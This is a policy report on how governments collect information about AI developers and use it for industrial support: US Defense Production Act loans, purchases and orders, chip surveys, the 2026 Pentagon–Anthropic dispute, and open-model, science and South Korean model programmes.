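| **Who holds the data** | Commission's AI Office | CAC for filings, economic ministries for capacity | AI Security Institute, in the science ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |
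| **Use for industrial support** | Requests must concern compliance | Capacity totals guide planning, and some cities reward filing | No general legal rule, depends on agreements | Survey meant for it, no stated bar on using safety results |

Of the four, only the European Union requires developers to give early notice of a large model, but it learns little about the businesses behind the models. China publishes the most names, and South Korea asks the most useful economic questions. No government in the table requires each developer to report regularly on what it intends to train over the next six months, as BIS would have.

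### When the collector is also the funder

Of the four, South Korea has most fully combined collection and support in one ministry. The ministry that would receive a developer's safety results also chooses which Korean teams get public computing power to build large models. It tests the teams' models at intervals and drops the weaker teams, so it learns far more about them than the Basic Act would require. Companies provide detailed, current information without the threat of a fine because they want the support, but the ministry gets this information only about applicants.

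The European Commission's AI Office has handled both oversight and industrial policy since it started in 2024, with units for safety and compliance and others for innovation and robotics research. The Commission also runs programmes such as GenAI4EU, to which it says it has committed nearly €700 million. In Britain, the science department houses both the AI Security Institute and a unit that invests in domestic AI. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered both information-sharing with the institute and possible investment in British data centres. China divides the work more, with the CAC receiving the filings and other ministries measuring capacity and planning investment. However, the planning and industry ministries co-signed the CAC's rules.

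Having one body do both jobs saves time. An official who has read a developer's security answers can tell whether a grant application makes sense, and agencies don't have to negotiate with each other for confidential files. BIS lacked this advantage because it does not buy for the armed forces.

The arrangement also gives officials a stake in what developers report. If a model that the Korean ministry had paid for crossed the threshold, the ministry would have to judge its safety and perhaps order its correction, which would embarrass the people who chose it. A developer hoping for more computing power would be slow to report an accident to the office that allocates it. Foreign companies worry that a government could use their confidential answers to help a domestic competitor. According to Newsit, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

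Officials could reduce these risks by separating the staff who receive safety reports from those who award money, and by promising companies that their answers will not affect their eligibility for funding, as BIS did in its survey of drug ingredients. European law offers some protection. *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's preamble, calls on authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and authorities must state the purpose of each request for information. An official who wanted a developer's compute figures for a subsidy decision would be safer asking for them again than reusing figures collected under the Act, but the developer could refuse a request made outside it.

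## How a finding becomes public support

In the United States, several bodies share the work that one ministry does in South Korea. BIS surveys an industry, another department (usually Defense) pays for production, and the President has to approve the reasons for the spending. The money comes through Title III of the Defense Production Act, which allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production for national defence. Under Title I, the government can instead order a company to supply it. In February 2026, officials threatened to use the Act against an AI developer.

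### From a shortfall to an award

GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, gives timings for some of these steps:

1. **Survey.** An agency, an industry, Congress or the President asks BIS to assess an industry, and pays for the work. An assessment generally takes 12 to 24 months.
2. **Shortfall.** Officials compare what defence programmes will need with what domestic companies can supply. Canadian companies count as domestic, as do British and Australian ones in some circumstances.
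3. **Private supply.** Officials ask whether companies will fill the gap in time without help.
4. **Tool.** Officials choose between lending, guaranteeing a private loan, buying the product and subsidising it.
5. **Determination.** The President states that the legal conditions for support exist. Defense Department officials told GAO that this takes 6 to 12 months.
6. **Notice.** The government tells the two congressional committees that oversee the Act about the shortfall, and about any support above $50 million.
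7. **Award.** The agency signs a contract and checks progress. The Defense Department does so every quarter, and follows some projects for up to five years after they end.

The survey and the determination together take between 18 months and three years. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in 18 months and nearly a hundredfold in three years. A finding that the country lacked a certain kind of model would probably be out of date before anyone signed a contract.

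Officials can also invest without a survey, because Title III does not require one. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, BIS completed or began 17 assessments, while three departments made 222 Title III investments. One assessment can support many investments, but officials presumably based some of the 222 on what they already knew as buyers.

For purchases and subsidies, which come under section 303 of the Act, the President must find three things:

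- The product is essential to national defence.
- Without government action, American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time.
- Support under section 303 is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

A survey can help most with the finding about industry, by asking companies what they plan to make and what is stopping them. President Trump made that finding for petroleum on 22 October 2026, blaming constrained financing, long lead times, permits, bottlenecks and weak supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A leading AI developer could cite long waits for chips and electricity, but would struggle to claim that it cannot raise money.

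Officials sometimes take the steps out of order. A week before Trump signed the petroleum finding, Vice President JD Vance announced that the government would use the Act to expand a refinery in Texas. Officials may have been relying on one of the five energy findings Trump had issued in April.

### Loans, guarantees and purchases

The table lists the three kinds of support, with the current rules and the changes proposed in H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act. The information comes mainly from the Congressional Research Service.

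| | Loan guarantees (section 301) | Direct loans (section 302) | Purchases and subsidies (section 303) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government does | Promises a private lender repayment if the borrower defaults | Lends its own money | Buys, promises to buy, subsidises or installs equipment |
| Who makes the finding | President or head of an authorised agency | President or head of an authorised agency | President personally |
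| Above $50 million | Notify Congress | Notify Congress | Notify Congress and obtain an act of Congress |
| Waiver of the rule above $50 million | In a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall | Same | Same |
| Who would make the finding under H.R. 7688 | The guaranteeing agency, in consultation | The lending agency, in consultation | A member of the interagency Defense Production Act Committee |
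| Threshold under H.R. 7688 | $100 million, no waiver | $100 million, no waiver | $100 million, no waiver and no act of Congress |

Loans suit a company that could make a profit but cannot borrow. Before making or guaranteeing a loan, officials generally have to find that the company cannot get credit elsewhere on reasonable terms. A small developer with an efficient training method might meet that test, but the largest AI companies almost certainly would not. Congress expressly allowed loans to non-profit research corporations and loans for developing technological processes.

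Agencies made only one Title III loan between 2018 and 2024, a $410 million loan to a maker of vaccines and medicines. Defense Department officials like loans because the government gets its money back, but they told GAO that their Title III office lacked the expertise to use them fully. In January 2025 another part of the department began using a separate authority to make loans of $10 million to $150 million to businesses in critical technologies. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report from the conservative Hudson Institute, finds that agencies have relied mostly on grants and made little use of loans and purchase commitments.

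In July 2025 the Defense Department took a new approach by agreeing to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It cited section 303 as its authority, although the section does not mention buying shares. H.R. 7688 would permit such deals only if the government held less than 15% of the company's shares and the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. Those conditions would rule out most investments in a leading AI developer.

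### How Presidents avoid the $50 million limit

The $50 million threshold applies to the total spent on one shortfall, so an agency cannot avoid it by dividing the money among several companies. Section 303's requirement for an act of Congress is a weaker check than it appears, because Presidents regularly waive it. GAO counted four broad waivers between 2018 and 2024, covering the pandemic, supply chains, "adversarial aggression" and essential medicines. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) reports that all five of Trump's April energy findings included a waiver.

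H.R. 7688 would remove the waivers, but also the requirement for an act of Congress to approve large awards. The committees would reliably be told about those awards instead. Presidents have waived the present rule so often that Congress would probably gain more than it lost. The bill would also limit each subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days if the President justified them. That could be long enough to help a developer adapt a model, but too short to keep an unprofitable supplier in business.

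### Whether Title III has paid for an AI model

It probably has not. GAO's breakdown of the 222 investments, worth about $3.2 billion, contains no category for AI models:

| Area | Amount, fiscal years 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic response and public health | $964 million |
| Strategic and advanced materials | $666 million |
| Electronics | $388 million |
| Chemicals | $316 million |
| Electric heat pumps | $250 million |
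| Missiles and munitions | $247 million |
| Space | $129 million |
| Biomanufacturing | $60 million |
| Power storage and generation | $43 million |
| Other | $139 million |

The "other" category includes shipbuilding, hypersonic weapons and directed energy, but GAO did not list everything in it, so it could include a small AI award. Larger awards since 2024 have gone mainly to minerals and energy. The closest link to AI is indirect. In April 2026 Trump justified support for coal power partly by the energy demands of AI, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

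The law is a smaller obstacle than its record of use suggests. Section 303 of the Defense Production Act allows support for moving emerging technologies from commercial research into defence use, a description that fits adapting a commercial model for the military quite well. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". Opponents could answer, as Mehra does, that Congress meant the Act for shortages of physical goods. No court has had to settle the question, because no President appears to have tried to use Section 303 this way.

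### What two chip surveys changed

Semiconductors are the best test of whether survey findings lead to public support. The Commerce Department has surveyed the industry twice in recent years, and the government has since committed tens of billions of dollars to it.

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for data on stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she might compel them if they refused. More than 150 responded, including nearly every major chip producer. Some foreign chipmakers worried about exposing their customers' secrets, and Taiwan's TSMC said it had left out customer-specific data.

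The department published its findings in January 2022. The typical customer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply in 2021, while typical demand had risen 17%. Most factories were already running above 90% of capacity, so chipmakers could produce little more without building new ones. The worst shortages were in older types of chip, including those that carmakers and medical device companies use.

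This was a good survey by the standards of Title III. It measured the shortfall, identified the type of product and explained why the industry could not respond quickly. The Biden administration used the five-day figure to press Congress for money, and in August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for chip factories.

But the survey did not determine the size or purpose of that programme. Congress had created the programme in a defence law of January 2021, and the Senate had approved about $52 billion for chips in June 2021, three months before the survey. The Senate's version already reserved $2 billion for older chips. Although the survey had found the worst shortages in other kinds of chips, the department later planned to spend about $28 billion of the factory money on the most advanced ones, because the country depended on Taiwan for them.

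The data were also old by the time companies received money. The department signed its first final award in September 2024, almost 32 months after publishing its findings. By then the shortage had long since eased and some chipmakers had too much capacity.

In January 2024 BIS began a compulsory survey of how American companies obtained older-generation chips, particularly from China, and it published its findings that December. About two-thirds of the products that used chips contained some from Chinese factories. That figure is easy to misread, because a product with one Chinese chip among hundreds counted the same as one that depended on them. About half of the companies did not know whether their products contained Chinese chips. This finding was probably more useful, because BIS could not have obtained it from trade statistics or public accounts.

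The findings had more influence on trade policy than on subsidies. By February 2024, within weeks of starting the survey, the department had proposed awards for older chips to two American companies, Microchip and GlobalFoundries, so the answers can have had little influence on those choices. President Biden had also announced in May 2024 that the tariff on Chinese chips would rise to 50%, seven months before BIS published anything. But when the administration opened a new trade investigation into China's older chips on 23 December 2024, Raimondo cited both figures. A year later the Trump administration concluded that China's practices justified tariffs, but set the new rate at zero until June 2027.

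In both cases, officials had largely chosen their policy before they had the survey results, and used the results to argue for it. Most of the money came from a law Congress had written for chips, not from Title III. A BIS survey of AI developers might likewise strengthen the case for a programme the government already wanted, but would be unlikely to lead to a new one.

### A worked case: one model for isolated systems

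Some military computers have no connection to any outside network, so they cannot use a model that runs only in its developer's data centres. Suppose BIS surveys 12 developers for the Defense Department. All 12 offer a general-purpose model over the internet, but only company A has a version that runs on isolated systems, and the department wants a second supplier.

The 11 other companies explain why they have no such version. Three say that their models cannot run outside their own data centres, two object to the department's terms of use, and six could adapt a model within a year but expect to lose money. A typical company among the six gives these figures:

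- It would cost $60 million to adapt the model and get it through security approval.
- The company would then spend $10 million a year supporting it.
- It expects the department to buy $20 million a year for three years, before a newer model replaces it.

The company's result would be:

3 × ($20 million − $10 million) − $60 million = −$30 million

The data show that American industry has many developers but only one current supplier for isolated systems, and that the others are unlikely to enter this market at the expected level of sales. Since 12 general-purpose models already exist, these findings don't justify paying anyone to train another. Officials who only counted developers would have missed the problem, and officials who were told that the country had "only one suitable model" might have funded a new model that wasn't needed.

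The table compares ways to bring in a second supplier. It ignores interest.

| Support | What the government spends over three years | Company's result | Size of the Title III action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million on purchases, if the company enters | −$30 million | None |
| Loan of $60 million | $60 million on purchases, and the company repays the loan | −$30 million | $60 million |
| Subsidy of $30 million | $60 million on purchases and $30 million in subsidy | $0 | $30 million |
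| Commitment to buy $30 million a year | $90 million on purchases | $0 | $90 million |

The company can get credit but lacks customers, so the loan does not help. The subsidy and the purchase commitment cost the same, but under the commitment the government pays only if the model works. The subsidy stays below the $50 million threshold, while the commitment would probably count in full toward it and need an act of Congress or a waiver. An official who wanted to avoid delay would therefore be tempted to choose the subsidy, even though it puts more public money at risk.

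A purchase commitment open to all six companies would be the best of the four options. Even then, the department might not need Title III, since it could sign an ordinary three-year contract without waiting for the President. If an ordinary contract would work, it is hard to argue that section 303 is the most practical method.

The survey does not show whether relying on company A is dangerous, which depends on its prices, reliability and terms. It also does not show whether the six companies' cost estimates are accurate. If the typical company had added $20 million to its estimate, the apparent loss would be $50 million. If the department bought $30 million a year instead of $20 million, there would be no loss, so the result depends as much on the department's own forecast as on the companies' answers.

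The survey may also have missed a solution by asking only developers. A defence contractor could copy an open-weight model onto an isolated system without the developer's help, though it would still have to secure and test the model. BIS should therefore ask contractors as well before concluding that only one model is available.

### Ordering a company to supply

Instead of paying for a second supplier, the government could use Title I to put pressure on the first. Title I gives it two main powers. It can place a priority order, which moves it to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies placed more than 2.5 million of these orders between 2018 and 2024, 84% of them from the Defense Department. The government can also force a company to accept a contract, or control how the company allocates its goods and services. It issued only one allocation order in those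 years, to keep protective equipment in the country during the pandemic.

The Pentagon faced a real version of the worked case in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. If he refused, the department would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model.

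Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) separately reported the threat, citing people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic confirmed it in a public statement. The company called the two threats contradictory, because one treated it as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act by that Friday.

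It is uncertain whether an order would have survived in court. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, a legal analysis, assumes that Hegseth meant Title I and distinguishes two possible demands:

- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could say that it wanted the same model on different terms, and could rely on the Act's broad language about allocating services on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the product, so the government was demanding something it does not sell. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply.
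- **A retrained Claude.** This would look much more like a new product. It might also force the company to express values that it rejects, which raises an unsettled question about free speech.

Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording may favour the government on the contractual limits, but adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not change course, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk. The department ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days.

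The courts have since divided, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In August a federal court in California set aside a designation made under one procurement law, because that law requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under another law. It reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. On that reading, the safeguards a developer trains into a model can disqualify the developer as a supplier, so BIS would need to ask about them before counting the military's suppliers.

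The shortage eased without Title I or Title III. By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight other companies. Those agreements did not guarantee working systems, and Axios had reported in February that Claude was ahead of the others in some military uses, such as offensive cyber operations. Still, competitors came forward within about three months, while a survey and a presidential finding would have taken at least 18 months.

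The dispute could make companies less willing to answer surveys. A developer that reports being the only one able to meet a military need might fear being compelled to supply it as much as it hopes for a contract. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources for emergencies. Their committee has to approve any long-term renewal of the Act. H.R. 7688 would allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would be weak if any of the dozens of national emergencies already in force qualified.

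### Objections to support based on surveys

Economists have long objected to industrial policy on the grounds that officials cannot pick winners, and this objection underlies Grabow's criticism of the Act. Title III's record gives critics some support. Of the $964 million for the pandemic and public health, about $730 million went to companies in financial difficulty. One company that had received money to make more medical swabs closed a factory in late 2023, when demand fell. Nearly two-thirds of completed projects with known results sustained existing capacity, according to *Defense Production Act*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Russell, 2025). That may have been the right aim during a pandemic, but it is less ambitious than creating new suppliers.

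Politics can also influence the choice. Roll Call describes awards that officials announced in the weeks before the November 2026 elections. They included $42 million for a gas pipeline supported by a New York Republican in a close race, and up to $50 million for power lines, announced in Virginia alongside a Republican congressman who also faced a serious challenge. Vance announced the Texas refinery expansion while campaigning for a Senate candidate. The projects also fit the administration's energy policy, and outsiders cannot tell how much politics mattered without knowing which projects the administration rejected. The $1 billion from Congress came with no written criteria for choosing projects.

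A survey helps officials avoid some of these mistakes if they use it to define a need and then let companies compete to meet it. In the worked case, officials would not have to guess which of the six companies was best. The Defense Department also requires companies to share the cost of its projects where practical, and companies paid about 28% of the total between 2018 and 2024. A company that must risk its own money has less reason to propose a hopeless project. But Title III does not require officials to hold a competition, and a President who has already chosen a company can ignore the survey.

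**Respondents shape their answers to their advantage.** Companies may exaggerate their costs to obtain a subsidy or hide a weakness to avoid new rules. An opinion article, RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), accuses defence companies of hiding weaknesses ahead of bans on Chinese magnets and circuit boards that take effect in January 2027. It says they first claimed to have the problem under control, then complained about the cost, and finally asked for more time. The article concerns lobbying, where companies can mislead more easily than in survey answers that a company official must certify under threat of prosecution.

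Certification works well for facts such as the number of chips a company owns, but badly for estimates. It would be hard to prove that the company in the worked case had lied about the $60 million. Officials can limit the harm from false estimates by comparing several companies' figures, checking them against accounts, and paying only for results. The Defense Department could also invite bids, since a company that inflated its costs would risk losing to one that had not.

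**Secrecy limits outside review.** Outsiders see at most a survey's totals, as with the chips, and in an industry with one supplier even a total would reveal too much. Auditors and members of Congress can sometimes see more, but the Hudson Institute found that records of the Act's use were fragmented. It could find no complete list of uses, and wrote that "no comprehensive assessment" had studied the Act's effects on the defence industrial base. It argues that billions of dollars have clearly helped individual companies, but that few studies show whether whole sectors became stronger. Its example is the roughly $96 million that three makers of circuit boards and related electronics received in 2023. Three years later, according to RealClearDefense, trade associations were still trying to delay the ban on Chinese circuit boards.

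GAO's findings support the complaint. The agency that ran Title III loans during the pandemic declined to assess the programme's overall effectiveness, saying other departments were better placed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates use of the Act, had not collected or shared lessons from the Defense Department's 30 years of Title III awards, but accepted GAO's recommendation to start. H.R. 7688 would require a public or internal "dashboard" recording all actions under the Act, and annual reports on the effectiveness of investments under the Act.

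This objection is the most serious of the four because it weakens the replies to the others. Competition, cost-sharing and payment by results may all improve Title III awards, but nobody has collected enough evidence to show by how much. Officials could publish more without exposing survey answers. For example, they could state what capability each award was meant to create and whether it still existed five years later.

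**Private spending far exceeds public funds.** The $3.2 billion that three departments invested over seven years would cover about a month of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The $50 million that triggers the strictest rules for section 303 would cover about 11 hours of it. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, but the largest items that the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even if Congress granted the full request and the department spent it all on AI, it would cover about nine months of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

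Title III could therefore do little to increase the number of developers training the largest models, but it could have more effect on products that those developers ignore because the market is small. In the worked case, $30 million determines whether a second supplier enters, although each of the companies might spend that much on computing in a day. The department would be paying them to work on a product they would otherwise ignore, so it needs to know what would persuade them.

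## Which kinds of models governments have supported, and on what information

Title III has probably never paid for an AI model. Governments have supported models mainly through research grants, purchase contracts and free or cheap computing time, which officials can use without first finding that industry cannot supply a product. None of the programmes below appears to have started with a compulsory count of developers like the one BIS proposed. Officials relied on applications, public benchmarks, their own tests and political aims, in a mix that depended on the type of model.

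### Open-weight models in the United States

The American government first studied open-weight models as a possible danger. Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department for advice on them, and the department's NTIA responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered restricting the release of such models, promoting it, or leaving them unrestricted while monitoring them closely. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

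The monitoring plan in NTIA's *Recommendations* has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** Officials would study both open and closed models, because what the best closed models can do now suggests what open models will do later.
2. **Evaluate it.** For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.
3. **Act on it.** If the extra risk from open models substantially outweighed the extra benefit, officials could restrict access to some models or protect the likely targets of misuse.

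NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time an open model takes to match a new ability of the best closed models. Officials would need to prepare within that time, because nobody can recall an open model after release. CAISI's comparisons suggest the runway is short. They put leading Chinese open-weight models only four to eight months behind American ones. An ordinary BIS assessment takes at least 12 months, so if BIS began one when a closed model gained a dangerous ability, open models would probably have matched that ability before the assessment ended.

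The plan needed information that the government did not have. NTIA cited the reporting requirement in Biden's order as a step towards better evidence, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond effectively. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

NTIA also suggested subsidising open models, and thought the National AI Research Resource was a promising way to do so. It explained at length how officials would decide whether to restrict a model, but offered no comparable test for subsidising one.

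The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made support the main aim of its policy on open models. It argued that these models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It also argued that the country needed leading open models founded on American values. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights. The government would help start-ups and academics obtain computing power, partly by continuing the National AI Research Resource, and would encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan set aside no money to train an open model that could compete with the best models.

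This was mainly a political choice, informed by public evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the model's benchmark scores and popularity had already persuaded many people in Washington that China might set the standard for open models. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the autumn, after the plan came out.

The clearest case of federal money for an open general-purpose model is the $75 million that the National Science Foundation awarded in August 2025 to a project led by Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Nvidia added $77 million. The five-year project is to build models for scientific research and publish their weights, training data and code. The foundation chose it through a competition for research infrastructure, so it relied mainly on Ai2's proposal and its record of publishing such models.

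The combined $152 million would cover less than a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The money can give researchers a model whose inner workings they can study, but it is unlikely to produce the competitor to China's open-weight models that the House Homeland Security Committee called for in November 2026.

The administration already wanted American open models, so better data on performance would probably not have changed the Action Plan. Data on price and adoption could have made the plan's aim more precise. The committee's finding was about what customers could buy at a given price, which a grant for research models does little to change.

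Officials also lack good information on why American companies that could release a competitive open-weight model have not done so. A company may fear losing revenue from its closed models or worry about misuse. Public money could help with lost revenue, but it would not make the model safer to release. BIS could ask the few companies concerned about their reasons in an ordinary survey.

### Whether open models widen the military's choice

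The argument for supporting open models on defence grounds appears most fully in CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank. CSIS started from the cost of training. Large models need so much money, data and hardware that the industry may shrink to a few suppliers, as American shipbuilding and aerospace did. Open models could counter this in several ways:

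- **Choice of supplier.** A small contractor can adapt an existing open model for flight control or intelligence analysis without training its own.
- **Maintenance.** A model in a weapon may need retraining as conditions change. If the military has the weights, it can ask several companies to bid for the work. With a closed model, it normally has to go back to the developer.
- **Security.** The military can run an open model on its own machines without having to vet an outside developer to operate it there, and more people can look for flaws in it.
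- **Neglected uses.** Specialists can adapt open models for work that large developers ignore because the market is small.

The maintenance argument rests on the Pentagon's experience with hardware. When a manufacturer keeps the technical data for an aircraft, the military depends on that manufacturer for repairs. CSIS cites the Army's choice of a new assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open designs. By this reasoning, model weights are worth paying for, as repair manuals are.

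CSIS acknowledged that well-resourced companies had developed many of the competitive open models. Open weights therefore increase competition among the contractors who adapt models more than among the companies that train them. If the few companies that pay for training stop releasing weights, contractors can keep using the old models but will fall behind. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and American forces would be unlikely to accept those.

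The buyer of an openly released model is still bound by the developer's terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American national security agencies. The licence is harder to enforce on a copy that the military runs itself, but a contractor that broke it would still be taking a legal risk. An adversary can also download the same model and study its weaknesses before encountering it in use.

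Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon strengthens CSIS's argument about dependence, because the military could not simply hand Claude to another company to modify. An open model of similar quality would have given the military an alternative, but there is no evidence that one was available.

CSIS called its evidence preliminary. It asked the Defense Department to assess the industrial base for foundation models and to collect data on where its systems used open models, how many newer suppliers depended on them, and how much money the models cost or saved. These data would be more useful than a count of developers. If 40 contractors had built products on one open model, for example, officials would know what the military stood to lose if the model's developer stopped releasing new versions.

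### Models for science: the Genesis Mission

The largest American programme for specialised models is for science. In the November 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump told the Energy Department to build a platform that would use the government's scientific data to train foundation models for research, and create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

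Most of the $320 million in the Department of Energy's first large announcement went to its own laboratories. According to the American Institute of Physics, the total included $30 million for a consortium at Argonne National Laboratory to build models for several scientific fields, and $40 million for a shared service to host models and data. The consortium's models are meant to be "self-improving", according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

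The department then invited outside proposals and received more than 5,000 submissions, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. In July 2026 it selected 278 projects after a merit review, in which specialists judge each proposal. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gives the leaders of these projects as follows:

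| Lead organisation | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 168 |
| National laboratories | 87 |
| Companies | 19 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 |

In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger projects worth $159 million, bringing the first-year total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some of the 12 will produce models or the data to train them. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and the University of Washington will build tools to predict and design enzymes. Others use AI to run particle accelerators, design chips or simulate a fusion machine.

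UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing Science News, puts the first year's spending at $434 million and says that most of the July grants last nine months, so their results are not due until about spring 2027. The department also relies on companies for the general-purpose models it offers the research teams. Partners have committed $2.5 billion in tools and computing, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). That is nearly six times what the government reportedly spent in the first year, though companies may have valued their contributions at list prices.

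The Energy Department could justify this programme without knowing how many companies train large models. It owns data and laboratories that private developers lack, so it funds work they would struggle to do. Reviewers still had to judge applicants' methods mainly from their proposals, and the department made the larger October awards before the July projects had finished.

Information about safety might have made more difference. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to fit most of the definition of a dual-use foundation model but had only about seven billion parameters, too few to qualify. An enzyme-design model could fall outside the definition in the same way and still have harmful uses. Officials setting conditions for a grant would want to know about those uses, and they can ask for tests as part of the award.

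### The Pentagon's contracts

The Defense Department has mostly bought access to general-purpose models and paid developers to adapt them. Its 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were prototype agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, so the ceiling is a poor measure of how much support the company received.

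The department had information from the companies' proposals and its own earlier trials. Public benchmarks would also have shown that these four developers were among the strongest, but they were less useful for judging whether a model would behave reliably in military use. The department announced xAI's contract less than a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, published antisemitic posts, and a former Pentagon employee told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition.

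In its *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended that senior Department of Defense officials for AI, research and testing jointly set department-wide standards for the robustness, security and transparency of dual-use foundation models bought through defence suppliers. It also wanted the department to invest in testing tools that industry neglected.

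With such standards, officials could have compared the four companies on the same tests before awarding money. The tests would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, which was about how the department would be allowed to use the model. Officials could read Anthropic's published usage policy before they signed, so in this case they had the necessary information but had not settled the disagreement.

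The government would have learned little from a count of developers, because every company that could plausibly supply a leading model was already well known. It is less clear whether the contracts helped create new capacity, since all four developers would have trained their models without them.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea has used capability data most directly to decide who receives support. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to build Korean foundation models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Competing companies would receive graphics chips (GPUs), data and help with recruiting, and the ministry would cut one team about every six months until two remained.

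The ministry chose the first five teams from documents and presentations, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. At this stage it was relying largely on what applicants said they could do. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the chosen teams. The ministry turned down Kakao, KT and another start-up, Motif Technologies, among others.

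In the first round, from January 2026, the ministry judged finished models, giving up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinions and 25 for user experience. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped both NC AI and Naver. According to DigitalToday, Naver passed the benchmark test but failed on independence. The Korean press had reported that Naver's model used a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

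That was a reasonable ground for exclusion from a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but the aim was political and no benchmark could have settled the matter. The ministry then held an extra competition to fill the empty place and chose Motif, which it had rejected in August 2025.

In the second round, Motif's model scored far higher in August than its rivals on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used index that combines several benchmarks. The ministry still eliminated it. The table gives each model's score, and that score as a share of the 63 points that Anthropic's Claude Opus had at the time.

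| Team | Index score | Share of the best score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

The ministry did not publish each team's marks. It released only averages and the gap between the best and worst team in each category, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026):

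| Category | Points available | Average | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

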